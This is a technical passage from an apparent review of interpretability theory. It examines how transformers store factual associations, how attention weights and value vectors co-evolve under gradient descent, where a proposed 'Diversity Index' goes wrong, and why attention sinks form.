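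Such a matrix can store almost d² associations only because the vectors overlap. If every token had its own dimension, the matrix could store just d. Random, nearly perpendicular vectors are enough to reach the higher capacity, provided that each input has a different output. Looking up one token then returns its answer plus some interference from all the others, but the right answer still has the highest score. For the theory of Wang and colleagues, this overlap means that a sentence about Mowdy slightly changes the columns of tokens it doesn't contain.

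Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, studied whether gradient descent can learn with overlapping vectors. Their model sees L random tokens, one of which carries a special mark, and has to find the marked token and return the answer paired with it. They analysed three gradient steps and derived a condition for near-perfect accuracy. One part of it, again up to logarithmic factors, is

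N × d × √m ≥ V × L²,

where N is the number of training examples, d the length of the vectors, m the width of the feed-forward layer and V the size of the vocabulary. When this part is the binding one, doubling the length of the prompt requires four times as many examples, or vectors four times as long. For short prompts, a model can come close to the minimum size and the minimum number of examples at once. For long prompts, it has to exceed one of them. Models trained for longer showed a similar pattern. The task has no relations, so these results show the cost of packing tokens together but don't bear on whether a model can add its way to a fact.

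### Names that contain their answers

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) studies the case that addition cannot handle. All relations in its data share one set of possible answers, and each relation pairs subjects with answers at random. In the paper's construction, a subject's vector has one block per relation, which encodes the answer to that relation. Ann's vector would have "Paris" in the block for birthplaces and "Rome" in the block for places of death. The feed-forward layer passes on only the block for the relation in the prompt.

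For N subjects and R relations, the vectors need only about 6R log N entries, and the feed-forward layer can be similarly narrow. The facts still take up space, but in the table of token vectors instead of the layers that process them. The paper also proves that R attention heads can do the selecting without a feed-forward layer. This doesn't contradict the proof about Ann and Bob, which concerns a name whose attention weight is the same for every relation.

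Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds this solution. With 16 relations, models that could adjust their token vectors memorised everything once the vectors had 128 entries, while models with fixed random vectors needed 512. A linear map for each relation could recover the answer from the subject's vector almost perfectly in the models with adjustable vectors, but no better than chance in those with fixed vectors.

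The researchers tested what the feed-forward layer had learned by freezing it, inventing new random facts, and rewriting only the subjects' vectors to encode them. With the frozen layer, the model answered many questions about the new facts without further training. The layer had therefore learned a general method of selecting answers, since a table of specific subject-relation pairs would not have worked for new facts.

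The mistakes of models that were too small also support this. In 78% to 84% of errors, the model gave the right subject's answer to a different question, such as Ann's place of death when asked for her birthplace, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This mistake made up 39% of errors in models with fixed random vectors and 84% in models with trained vectors, when both had similar accuracy of about 57%.

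For large pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence. In five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained linear maps to predict the answer's first token from the vector at the last subject token. The maps for three of these models ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of the facts in an established Wikipedia dataset that the model knew, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, which suggests that real models build such vectors gradually instead of storing them in the token table.

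As in the theory of Wang and colleagues, a subject's vector contains its answers, much as a support vector does. In this account, however, the vector also records which question each answer belongs to, and the relation selects from those answers rather than adding votes of its own.

### Whether trained models add

The main evidence that real models add contributions together comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer directly changed the score of each possible answer, and split each head's contribution among the tokens it came from.

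Some attention heads drew at least ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads raised the same attributes whatever the question, including "basketball" for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads showed the reverse pattern, raising the scores of many countries or many sports regardless of the subject. Mixed heads did both. Feed-forward layers at the last position mostly raised all answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. Most of these components could not produce the correct answer on their own, but their combined output could.

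This resembles the table for "Mowdy" and "home", with two important differences. First, the subject heads read a vector that earlier layers had enriched with facts about the subject, so the addition comes after a non-linear lookup. Second, the relations Chughtai and colleagues describe, such as sports, countries and capitals, mostly have separate answers, and addition is sufficient in that case. Their dataset was small and written by hand, and they kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. In a 2026 summary of the literature, Popovič and Färber still describe recall as several mechanisms whose contributions add up.

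Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the separation of subject and relation by copying internal states between prompts. Agarwal took the state at the final position of a prompt asking for the language of Japan and inserted it at the same position in a prompt asking for the capital of France. The inserted state carried the relation, and the model usually applied it to the subject already in the prompt. At the best layer for each of four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, this produced answers like "French" in 79% to 86% of comparable cases, while the model copied the donor prompt's answer, such as "Japanese", in at most 11%.

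Information about the subject began to control the final position 10 to 16 layers later than information about the relation, though it was available at the subject's own position from the start. This shows that the two reach the final position separately, but not how the model combines them. The model could add them, so that if "language" supports all languages and "France" supports everything French, "French" gets the most total support. It could also select the language from a list of facts about France, which would give the same answer.

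Facts that change over time provide a sharper test, because the same answer can be right for different subjects in different years. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that the models recalled correctly for at least two different years.

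The year affected the answer by two routes. The subject's tokens attended to it in the early and middle layers, and the final position attended to it directly from the middle layers on. The two contributions added together, which is consistent with the account given by Chughtai and colleagues.

Within the first route, most of the year's influence on the subject's state was specific to that subject. Inserting the subject's state from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised the score of the 2010 answer, lowered that of the 2020 answer and barely changed the others. If the year merely added its own support, as a token does in the one-layer model, this change would be much the same for every subject. Niwa and colleagues estimated such a shared change from other subjects and found that it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Changing the relation also altered which attention heads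 read the subject's state, far more than changing the year did.

Models also seem to keep pairings intact for facts stated in the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asked about one of the people. In the later middle layers, the model's state after the question depended on whether the fact about that person came first or second in the list. This position explained 29% to 66% of the relevant variation in three models, and the person's place in the list of names explained none. A model that finds the whole statement about Bob avoids adding up separate support from "Bob" and "eats", but it can do this only when the prompt contains the fact.

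## Why tokens with fewer answers gain attention

The reference state fixes only the product of a token's attention weight and its support vector, so "Mowdy" could get its influence from a large weight and a short vector, or from a small weight and a long one. Wang and colleagues determine which using a quantity that stays constant during training and makes the weight and the vector grow together.

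### Attention and support grow together

Take a single training example. For each possible answer o, let g_o be the usual push on its score: 1 − p if the answer is correct and −p if it is not. If token s appears once in the prompt, gradient descent with very small steps changes its parameters at the rates

dy_(o,s)/dt = η_Y z_s g_o

dz_s/dt = η_Z (g₁ y_(1,s) + g₂ y_(2,s) + … + g_N y_(N,s)).

Here η_Y and η_Z are the learning rates for support and attention, and N is the number of possible answers. A token's support changes faster when the token has more attention. Its attention rises when its support already moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss.

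Write g · y_s for the sum in brackets and ‖y_s‖² for the squared length of the support vector, which is the sum of its squared entries. Then

d/dt (z_s² / η_Z) = 2 z_s (dz_s/dt) / η_Z = 2 z_s (g · y_s)

d/dt (‖y_s‖² / η_Y) = 2 y_s · (dy_s/dt) / η_Y = 2 z_s (g · y_s).

The right-hand sides are identical, so

z_s² / η_Z − ‖y_s‖² / η_Y = constant.

This holds for each example, so it also holds for any mixture of examples. If the token appears several times in a prompt, both rates increase by the same factor.

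The proof in the paper's appendix uses this form. The theorem in the main text also squares the learning rates, giving z_s²/η_Z² − ‖y_s‖²/η_Y². That expression changes at the rate 2 z_s (g · y_s)(1/η_Z − 1/η_Y), so in general it stays constant only if the two learning rates are equal, but the theory assumes that η_Y is much larger than η_Z.

Suppose the support vector starts at zero and the attention weight at a small positive number ε. Then

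z_s² = ε² + (η_Z/η_Y) ‖y_s‖².

If η_Y is 100 times η_Z and ε is negligible, a support vector of length 3 corresponds to an attention weight of 0.3, and one of length 1 to a weight of 0.1. The weight can never fall below ε, so no token in this model loses attention in absolute terms, although "Home" can fall behind "Mowdy".

### Frequency matters most at the start

The same two equations determine which tokens build up support first, but the conserved quantity does not show this order, and Wang and colleagues do not derive it. The growth rates below and the two later tests of their Diversity Index are new calculations rather than published results.

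At the start of training, all scores are close to zero, so the model gives each of the N answers a probability of 1/N. Averaged over the examples that contain token s, the push on answer o is then q_o − 1/N, where q_o is that answer's share in the token's answer distribution. The length of this average push is

√((q₁ − 1/N)² + … + (q_N − 1/N)²) = √(concentration − 1/N).

If the token appears in a share f_s of all training examples, its attention weight after time t is ε cosh(rate × t), with

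rate = √(η_Y η_Z) × f_s × √(concentration − 1/N).

The function cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ, so the weight is nearly flat at first and then grows exponentially.

For tokens A to D in the earlier table (the surname, "home", "Lexington" and "matriculated"), the rates are in the ratio 8.7 : 0 : 831 : 0. "Home" and "matriculated" gain nothing, whatever their frequency, because each token's answers are all equally common. "Lexington" has slightly more diverse answers than the surname but appears 100 times as often, so its rate is 96 times as high. By the time the attention weight of "Lexington" has increased tenfold, the surname's has increased by about 0.05%.

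Frequency also outweighs diversity in biographies like those of Wang and colleagues. Suppose each of the five attributes has 100 equally common answers, for 500 in total. "Mowdy" appears in 25 sentences with five answers, so its relative rate is 25 × √(0.2 − 0.002) ≈ 11. A word found in only one university template appears in 5,000 sentences with 100 answers, so its relative rate is 5,000 × √(0.01 − 0.002) ≈ 447. The template word therefore initially gains attention about 40 times as fast as the surname. Even the initial "C." has a rate of roughly 700, because the 3,850 people who share it are by chance not spread perfectly evenly among the possible answers, and this imbalance is multiplied by its 96,000 sentences.

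These rates apply only while the model's predictions are close to uniform. Once the model has learned from the template words to rule out birthdays and employers, training changes those words' support less on average, while every sentence about Mowdy's university still increases the surname's support for "Kentucky". The equations therefore suggest that the model learns to recognise the question before it learns about the person.

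The formula also compares a token's answers with a uniform distribution, not with the overall frequencies of the answers. If 97% of all people in the data went to Kentucky, "home" would at first gain attention as fast as "Lexington", although "home" adds no information.

### The Diversity Index

Wang and colleagues look at the end of training instead. They assume that each support vector has reached its reference state, where z_s y_(o,s) equals

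b_o = ln Pr(s | o) + (1/L) ln Pr(o).

If B is the sum of the squares of b_o over all answers, then ‖y_s‖² = B/z_s². Putting this into the conserved quantity, with the constant set to zero, gives

z_s² = (η_Z/η_Y) × B/z_s², and therefore z_s = (η_Z/η_Y)^¼ × B^¼.

The Diversity Index is a constant minus this predicted attention weight, so a token with a high index is predicted to get little attention. In the paper, the learning rates appear under a square root instead of a fourth root, which follows from the squared learning rates in the main text. This factor is the same for every token, so it does not affect their ranking.

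The paper's explanation of the index contains a more important mistake. It describes "the" as a word with a high index and adds that ln Pr(s | o) is typically negative with a large absolute value, but for a common word the absolute value is small. If "the" occurs in 90% of the examples for every answer, each logarithm is −0.11, compared with −6.9 for a word that occurs in 0.1% of them. These small absolute values make B small, so the formula predicts little attention for "the", whereas large ones would lead it to predict a lot.

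### A test with three tokens

The formula therefore predicts more attention for rare words, whether or not they are informative. Suppose there are four equally common answers, and the prompt is long enough that the term (1/L) ln Pr(o) is negligible. The table compares three tokens by how often they occur in the examples for each answer.

| Token | Share of each answer's examples that contain it | B | Predicted attention (B^¼) | B after subtracting the mean | Predicted attention after subtracting the mean |
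|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, uninformative | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 7.7 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 0.25, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 145.1 | 3.47 | 22.9 | 2.19 |
| Rare, uninformative | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 190.9 | 3.72 | 0 | 0 |

The raw formula gives the highest attention to the rare token that says nothing about the answer.

Training that starts from zero cannot produce this result. In any example, the pushes on all the answers add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so the entries of a support vector that starts at zero always add up to zero. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove a general version in *Transformative or Conservative?*. They show that in the last layer of a classifier that ends in softmax, the sum of each input's weights over all the classes stays constant during training.

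The reference state violates this condition because all its entries are negative. Subtracting the mean of b_o from every entry fixes this without changing any prediction, since adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. Only the informative token then receives attention, as the last column shows.

The correction also removes the effect of frequency. If a token appears ten times as often with every answer, its corrected value of B stays the same, because each logarithm rises by the same amount. Frequency therefore strongly affects attention at the start of training but has no effect at the corrected end point.

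### When more answers bring more attention

The correction has a cost for the claim that fewer answers bring more attention. Suppose there are N equally common answers and a token occurs mainly with k of them. Let ln Pr(s | o) be higher by a fixed gap G for these k answers than for the others. After subtracting the mean, k entries equal G(1 − k/N) and the other N − k entries equal −Gk/N. The sum of their squares is

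G² × k(N − k)/N.

The predicted attention to a token rises with its number of answers, k, until k reaches half the number of possible answers, N/2. With 100 possible answers, a token with five answers gets 1.5 times as much attention as a token with one, and a token with 50 gets 2.2 times as much. Beyond 50 answers, the predicted attention falls, reaching zero when the token occurs equally often with all 100. A support vector that separates 50 answers from the other 50 is longer than one that separates a single answer from the other 99.

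A token with more answers may have a smaller gap, because the same number of appearances has to cover all of them. If G falls by ln k for this reason, and the gap for a single answer is 5.5, attention peaks at about 20 answers instead of 50, so the reversal is weaker but still occurs.

Among equally frequent tokens, the rule that those with fewer answers get more attention therefore describes the start of training better than the end. Late in training, the theory still predicts different attention for tokens that favour some answers and tokens that favour none, but it can predict more attention for a template word than for "Mowdy". For example, with 500 possible answers and equal gaps, it predicts that a word with 100 universities as answers gets twice as much attention as a surname with five answers.

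Template words could still get less attention than the surname because several of them contribute to the same gap. If ten words always occur together and divide the gap equally, each contributes only G/10. Attention is proportional to the square root of the gap, so each word's attention falls by a factor of 3.2, to about 63% of the surname's. This drop would be due to redundancy, not to the diversity of the words' answers.

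### An earlier theory with softmax attention

Three results in *Scan and Snap* offer an independent view of how attention develops. Tian and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, whose output they rescale to length 1. In their data, each next token, such as "Kentucky", determines the last token of the prompt and the probability of every other token in it. They assume that

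- prompts are very long and carry no position information,
- all parameters start at zero,
- support learns much faster than attention, and
- all next tokens are equally frequent.

They also assume that the attention outputs for different next tokens barely overlap, and that the vocabulary is much larger than the square of the number of next tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there would have to be far fewer than 224 next tokens, so this condition is hard to meet in ordinary text.

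Discriminative bias is the tendency of distinct tokens to gain attention and of common tokens to lose it. A common token provably loses attention if it is the only common token and at least one next token has a distinct token of its own. The conditions are more complicated when there are several common tokens, as in any real sentence.

Frequency bias means that, among distinct tokens that belong to the same next token, the most frequent one gains attention over the others. Suppose one token makes up 20% of the text before "Kentucky" and another makes up 10%. The first initially receives twice as much attention in total. According to Tian and colleagues' formula, once the first token's score before softmax has risen by 1, it receives 4.8 times as much. If two tokens have similar frequencies, either can end up with more attention, depending on their starting scores. Tian and colleagues suggest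 that this could help different attention heads, which start from different random values, settle on different combinations of words.

The third result is a slowdown that they call snapping. With K next tokens and a vocabulary of M tokens, it begins after about 2K ln M / η_Y training steps, or about 140 steps for K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 1. The leading token's advantage can grow roughly as a power of the number of steps before this point but grows only logarithmically afterwards, so attention looks frozen although training has not converged. They derive this for a single common token and a single last token, and they make several further approximations.

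The slowdown prevents one token from taking all the attention. A higher learning rate for support starts the slowdown sooner, so attention stays spread over more tokens. Tian and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with two next tokens and a vocabulary of 30. Attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens when the learning rates were equal, but it was more even, and training converged faster, when the rate for support was ten times higher. In Wikipedia text, attention in the first layer of one-layer and three-layer models also became concentrated and then froze.

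Like the growth rates above, these theorems imply that frequency and a narrow set of answers both help a token gain attention. They don't rank tokens with two, five or 50 answers, because all of these count as common.

### Softmax turns attention into a competition

The conserved quantity of Wang and colleagues relies on linear attention. With softmax, a token can gain weight only at the expense of the others in the prompt. If a_s is the resulting weight of token s and ȳ is the weighted average of all the support vectors in the prompt, the score z_s changes at the rate

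dz_s/dt = η_Z a_s (g · y_s − g · ȳ).

With softmax, a token's score rises only if its support improves the prediction by more than the prompt's average. Suppose "Mowdy" and "home" each have half of the attention, with g · y_s equal to 0.6 for "Mowdy" and 0.2 for "home". The average is 0.4, so the score of "Mowdy" rises by 0.1 η_Z per unit of time and that of "home" falls by the same amount. With linear attention, both scores would rise. A common word can therefore lose attention under softmax even when its support is helpful.

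The term g · ȳ has no counterpart in the equation for support, so the two sides no longer cancel. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using eᶻ as the attention weight without dividing by the total. The constant quantity is then

z_s/η_Z − ½ ‖y_s‖²/η_Y,

although their version omits the factor ½.

In *JoMA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already derived such laws for linear and exponential attention. For softmax attention, half the squared length of a token's own weights still raises its score, but an extra term lowers it. This term is half the squared length of all tokens' weights, multiplied by the token's average share of attention. The derivation assumes that this average share stays constant, even though the theory is meant to describe how attention changes. In simulations, the complete expression still correlated strongly with the true scores, while neither of its two parts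 did so alone. The Diversity Index contains only the part that comes from the token's own support.

The same work suggests that tokens that lead early need not stay ahead. When the feed-forward layer is linear, a token's growth rate depends on the product of its frequency and how well it predicts the answer, which resembles the early growth rate above. Only the token with the largest product keeps growing without limit. When the feed-forward layer is non-linear, attention first concentrates on a few strong tokens, then spreads out as the weaker ones catch up.

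Tian and colleagues observed this pattern in models they trained on Wikipedia text, though it was weaker in checkpoints of Pythia and OPT, another family of open models. If it also applies to facts about people, a rare surname could lose attention to template words early in training and gain attention later.

### What a real attention layer conserves

A real attention layer does not have a separate attention weight and support vector for every token. All tokens share its query, key, value and output matrices, written Q, K, V and O. Marcotte and colleagues worked out every quantity that such a layer conserves under gradient descent with very small steps, whatever the data and the starting point. For one head, all of them are functions of

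QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. One expression balances queries against keys and the other balances values against outputs. Neither connects attention to support.

Marcotte and colleagues could not show that their list of conserved quantities was complete for layers with several heads. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that it is complete if the matrices have full rank and no two heads compute attention in the same way. Their proof also covers grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query heads share the same keys and values. No conserved quantity connects attention to support in that design either.

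Nguyen and Montúfar also show why such a law is missing. Every independent conserved quantity corresponds to a symmetry, a continuous change of the parameters that leaves the loss the same. In the model of Wang and colleagues, doubling z_s and halving y_s is one such change. With softmax, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others, and rescaling that token's support cannot undo this.

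These proofs rule out an exact law for all data, but not a tendency. In the softmax equation above, attention still rises for tokens whose support is more helpful than average, although this tendency does not yield a formula for the final attention weight.

The conserved quantity pairs large weights with long support vectors. Real models can depart far from this pattern, as attention sinks have large weights but short value vectors. Wang and colleagues leave attention sinks to future work.

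Even a genuine conservation law holds only approximately in practice, because training moves in steps of finite size. In the linear model, one step changes the conserved quantity by

η_Z (g · y_s)² − η_Y z_s² ‖g‖².

Marcotte and colleagues prove that, if the gradients stay bounded, the expected error of such a law is at most proportional to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound.

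They confirmed the dependence on the learning rate in a transformer trained on film reviews for only 50 steps. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that the errors also stayed bounded for an attention layer with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. However, Nguyen and Montúfar found that when a language model is trained for longer, conservation can deteriorate for some groups of parameters, even though the loss has fallen. Wang and colleagues scheduled 3.2 million steps of pre-training.

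### Adam and weight decay

Wang and colleagues trained their multi-layer models with AdamW. Unlike plain gradient descent, this optimiser rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, as its predecessor Adam does, and shrinks all parameters slightly at every step (weight decay).

Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam that has no memory and uses only the sign of each gradient. They searched numerically for conserved quantities in a two-layer linear network and an attention layer, and found none except when each matrix of the linear network was a single number. This exception does not apply to the model of Wang and colleagues, where z_s is a single number but y_s has an entry for every answer.

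A rule that uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, would also change which tokens gain attention first. If each step used the whole dataset, the attention weights of "Lexington" and the rare surname would rise equally fast. The weight of "home" would rise just as fast if its answers were even slightly unbalanced, say 251 examples for one university and 249 for another. Adam averages over recent batches, which weakens this effect. Still, in the small experiment from *Scan and Snap*, Tian and colleagues found that attention settled on different distinct tokens when they trained with Adam at learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

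Weight decay, by contrast, partly helps the theory. Marcotte and colleagues prove that quantities like the one above, which stay constant without weight decay, shrink exponentially with it. If attention and support have the same learning rate, the difference between z_s² and ‖y_s‖² therefore shrinks toward zero, and the starting values no longer matter.

The same balance follows without any conservation law if the training loss includes a penalty proportional to z_s² + ‖y_s‖². Predictions depend only on the product z_s y_s, and for a given product the penalty is smallest when z_s² = ‖y_s‖². This again makes attention proportional to B^¼, so the tokens rank as they do in the Diversity Index. The argument still assumes linear attention, and AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so it does not minimise this penalised loss exactly.

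### End points that training never reaches

The Diversity Index has no finite value for most surnames, because the reference state is infinite for every answer that a surname never occurs with. Similarly, the best possible support matrix in *Scan and Snap* contains infinite entries, which training cannot reach in a finite number of steps, so Tian and colleagues analyse the path of training rather than its end point.

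Replacing each zero value of Pr(s | o) with a small number makes it possible to calculate the index, but the result depends on the number chosen. Suppose "Mowdy" occurs in 0.1% of the examples for each of its answers and a template word occurs in 1% of the examples for each university. If the replacement is one billionth instead of one millionth, the predicted attention rises by 41% for "Mowdy" and by 32% for the template word, so the comparison between them depends on a number that does not come from the data.

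In actual training, the gap between the scores of a token's answers and the scores of all other answers stays finite. For a token that predicts a single answer by itself, this gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of times the token appears. A token seen 5,000 times would have a gap about 5.3 larger than one seen 25 times, since ln 200 ≈ 5.3. Longer training adds appearances of both tokens but preserves this difference, so a token's frequency continues to affect its attention.

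## What attention in trained models shows

Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on two one-layer models, one with linear attention and one with softmax attention. They trained both only to predict the first token of each answer, then compared each token's attention score with its Diversity Index. The theory predicts a negative correlation, since a high index stands for little attention. In both models, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were below −0.8. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rankings agree. A straight line therefore accounts for more than 64% of the variation in each model's attention scores.

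The softmax result is encouraging because the derivation of the index assumes linear attention. But the test combines two claims: that attention grows with the length of a token's support vector, and that this length matches the value predicted from the reference state. Plotting attention against the actual length of each support vector would test the first claim alone. With linear attention and very small training steps, squared attention plotted against squared length should form a straight line whatever the data, so a poor fit would show that this law fails at real step sizes. Plotting the length against the index would test the second claim.

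### Rare names and common template words

In the biographies, rare tokens usually have a narrower range of answers than common ones, because most rare tokens are parts of names and most common ones are template words. A model that attended more to tokens only because they were rare could therefore produce much the same correlation.

The published formula makes this problem worse because it favours rare tokens even when they are uninformative, as the earlier three-token example showed. The table below shows roughly how much attention the formula predicts. As before, the calculation assumes 100 equally common answers for each of the five attributes and replaces frequencies of zero with one millionth. The last row describes a kind of token that the biographies lack.

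| Token | Sentences | Distinct answers | Predicted attention, published formula | Predicted attention after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surname | 25 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.9 |
| A word from one university template | 5,000 | 100 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| The initial "C." | 96,000 | 500 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| A word from a template used only 25 times | 25 | 25 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The published formula ranks the first three tokens by rarity, and ranking them by number of answers gives the same order. Nearly all of the surname's value comes from the 495 answers it never occurs with, and a rare token cannot occur with most answers. The formula's prediction for the rare template word is almost the same as for the surname, although the template word has five times as many answers.

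Subtracting the mean makes the formula consistent with training from zero, but it also reverses the ranking of the surname and the common template word. Measured attention can match only one of these two rankings, so a strong correlation with the published index is not evidence for the corrected version.

Differences between kinds of token could also account for much of the correlation. If the tokens formed two groups, such as names and template words, with no relationship inside either group, the Spearman correlation could be no stronger than −0.75. With three equally large groups, it could reach −0.89. A value below −0.8 therefore requires either more than two groups or some relationship within the groups. Separate correlations for surnames and for template words would show which of these explains it.

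Wang and colleagues are also inconsistent about which tokens are diverse. In the main text, they treat template words as having diverse answers and therefore getting less attention. In an appendix, they call the same words less diverse than names to explain why models rely on the template in the middle of training. If template words can be classified either way, the theory could fit either result.

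### An experiment to separate the two

Invented biographies make it easy to vary frequency and diversity independently. One surname could belong to a single person with 25 biographies, and another to five people with five biographies each and no answers in common. Each surname would appear in 125 sentences and in the same places, but the first would have five different answers and the second 25.

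The competing accounts predict different results:

- If only frequency matters, both surnames get the same attention.
- According to the growth rates at the start of training, the surname with five answers gains attention 2.3 times as fast.
- The published index predicts slightly more attention for the surname with five answers, but the difference is under 1%.
- The corrected index predicts about a third more attention for the surname with 25 answers.

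The last two predictions again replace zeros with one millionth. Because the accounts of early and late training differ, the experiment should record attention throughout training. It should also use many surnames of each kind, assigned at random, so that differences in individual tokens' starting values average out.

A second comparison would keep the number of answers fixed and vary the frequency. Wang and colleagues already have suitable data, because the number of biographies varies by person in one of their settings. A surname with one biography occurs in five sentences and a surname with ten occurs in 50, but both have five answers. Any consistent difference in attention between such surnames would be an effect of frequency.

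### Tests on synthetic sequences and Wikipedia

The smallest experiment by Tian and colleagues includes a comparison of this second kind. Each sequence had 128 tokens and ended in one of two possible next tokens. Ten tokens in the vocabulary occurred with both next tokens, and each next token also had ten tokens that occurred only with it, ranging from rare to common. These exclusive tokens each had exactly one answer and differed only in frequency.

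Under ordinary gradient descent with equal learning rates, attention concentrated on the most common of these tokens, so frequency increased attention when diversity was constant. If the biographies worked the same way, the low frequency of names would reduce the attention they received, and any extra attention would have to come from something else, such as their narrow range of answers. The comparison is imperfect because a surname usually occurs once per sentence, while a common token occurs many times in a sequence of 128 tokens. Part of the common token's lead in total attention therefore comes from having more copies.

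Under Adam, the choice of tokens changed with the learning rate. Neither diversity nor frequency can explain this change, because each of these tokens had only one answer and the data was the same each time. Tian and colleagues left Adam to future work. Wang and colleagues used the related AdamW, so the attention patterns in their multi-layer models may also partly reflect the learning rate.

A larger synthetic test with more next tokens measured the entropy of attention over the exclusive tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens get most of the attention. Averaged over ten runs, it fell as the learning rate for attention rose. It increased with the learning rate for support once that rate was more than about twice the rate for attention. Both results fit the slowdown that the theory predicts.

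Tian and colleagues trained models on real text from two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText2 and WikiText103. The models had ordinary attention matrices and a single learning rate for all parameters. First-layer attention froze, as described earlier, even though the learning rate stayed constant. In the one-layer models, higher learning rates led to sparser attention on held-out text.

These tests measured how concentrated attention was, but not which words received it. They support the predicted narrowing and freezing, but provide little evidence on whether words with fewer answers receive more attention. Testing that on Wikipedia would require a graded measure of diversity, because every word that occurs only once counts as distinct.

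### Attention weights and value lengths

If attention and support grow together, tokens with large attention weights should also have long value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues measured both in BERT, which learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. They used 992 Wikipedia passages and all 144 attention heads, and measured each value vector's length after applying the head's output matrix.

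| Tokens in BERT | Share of all vectors | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|---|
| Separators between passages | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the text | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | 89.2% | −0.06 |

No group shows a positive correlation between attention weight and value vector length. Heads that give separators more weight tend to give them shorter value vectors, so the two effects largely cancel out. For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated.

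In BERT, excluding special markers, periods and commas lowers the correlation between frequency rank and value length from 0.75 to 0.69, and raises the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight from 0.06 to 0.28. Rarer words therefore receive somewhat more attention, which is consistent with names attracting attention because they are rare, but frequency is much more strongly correlated with value length. Weight and length can both rise with rarity here and still be unrelated in the table because the frequency figures average over all heads for each token, while the table compares individual vectors within heads.

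These results count against extending the theorem of Wang and colleagues to multi-layer models. They don't contradict the theorem itself, which applies to linear attention in a single layer. BERT has 12 layers with softmax attention, and by the middle layers the vector for a word also contains information about its neighbours.

GPT-2, which does predict the next token, also departs from the pattern. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, plotted attention weight against value vector length for 500,000 randomly selected pairs from each of two versions of the model, with 117 million and 774 million parameters. Many tokens that received very little attention had very long value vectors. By their arithmetic, a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a token that receives all of the attention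 but has a value vector of length 1.

Bricken and Pehlevan also trained two GPT-2 models from scratch, one of which rescaled every value vector to length 1. The two performed almost identically during training, so a model can perform well without differences in value length. Attention weights can't grow together with value lengths in the rescaled model, because those lengths are fixed. Testing whether tokens with fewer answers still get more attention in that model would show whether the pattern depends on the mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose.

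### Attention sinks

In many next-token models, the first token of the text is an attention sink, which means it receives a large share of attention even when it is only a marker with no content. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which draws on work by Gu and colleagues (2024) and Barbero and colleagues (2025). Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting it on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. It also stops information at different positions mixing too much over many layers.

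Sinks appear to be useful to the model. Barbero and colleagues found that removing the opening marker from a trained model's input can make the model perform much worse, especially on long texts.

Zhang and colleagues measured sinks in diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The sinks move from step to step and often fall on blanks or white space. The team compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary tokens from each of two models, LLaDA and Dream. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. At LLaDA's averages, a sink with an attention weight of 0.6 contributes a vector of length 1.4, slightly shorter than the 1.5 from an ordinary token with a weight of 0.2.

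They then gave diffusion models an extra token to serve as a sink. Every other token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information from the text. During training, the models learned to put a large share of their attention on this token. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, rose from 35% to 49% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 60% to 61% in one with 1.5 billion. Most other scores also improved, though a few fell. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the start.

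The extra token is a difficult case for the claim that tokens with diverse answers get little attention. It occurs in every training example, so its answers are as diverse as the data allows. It provides no information about which answer is right, yet it gets a lot of attention. The same is true of an opening marker in a next-token model.

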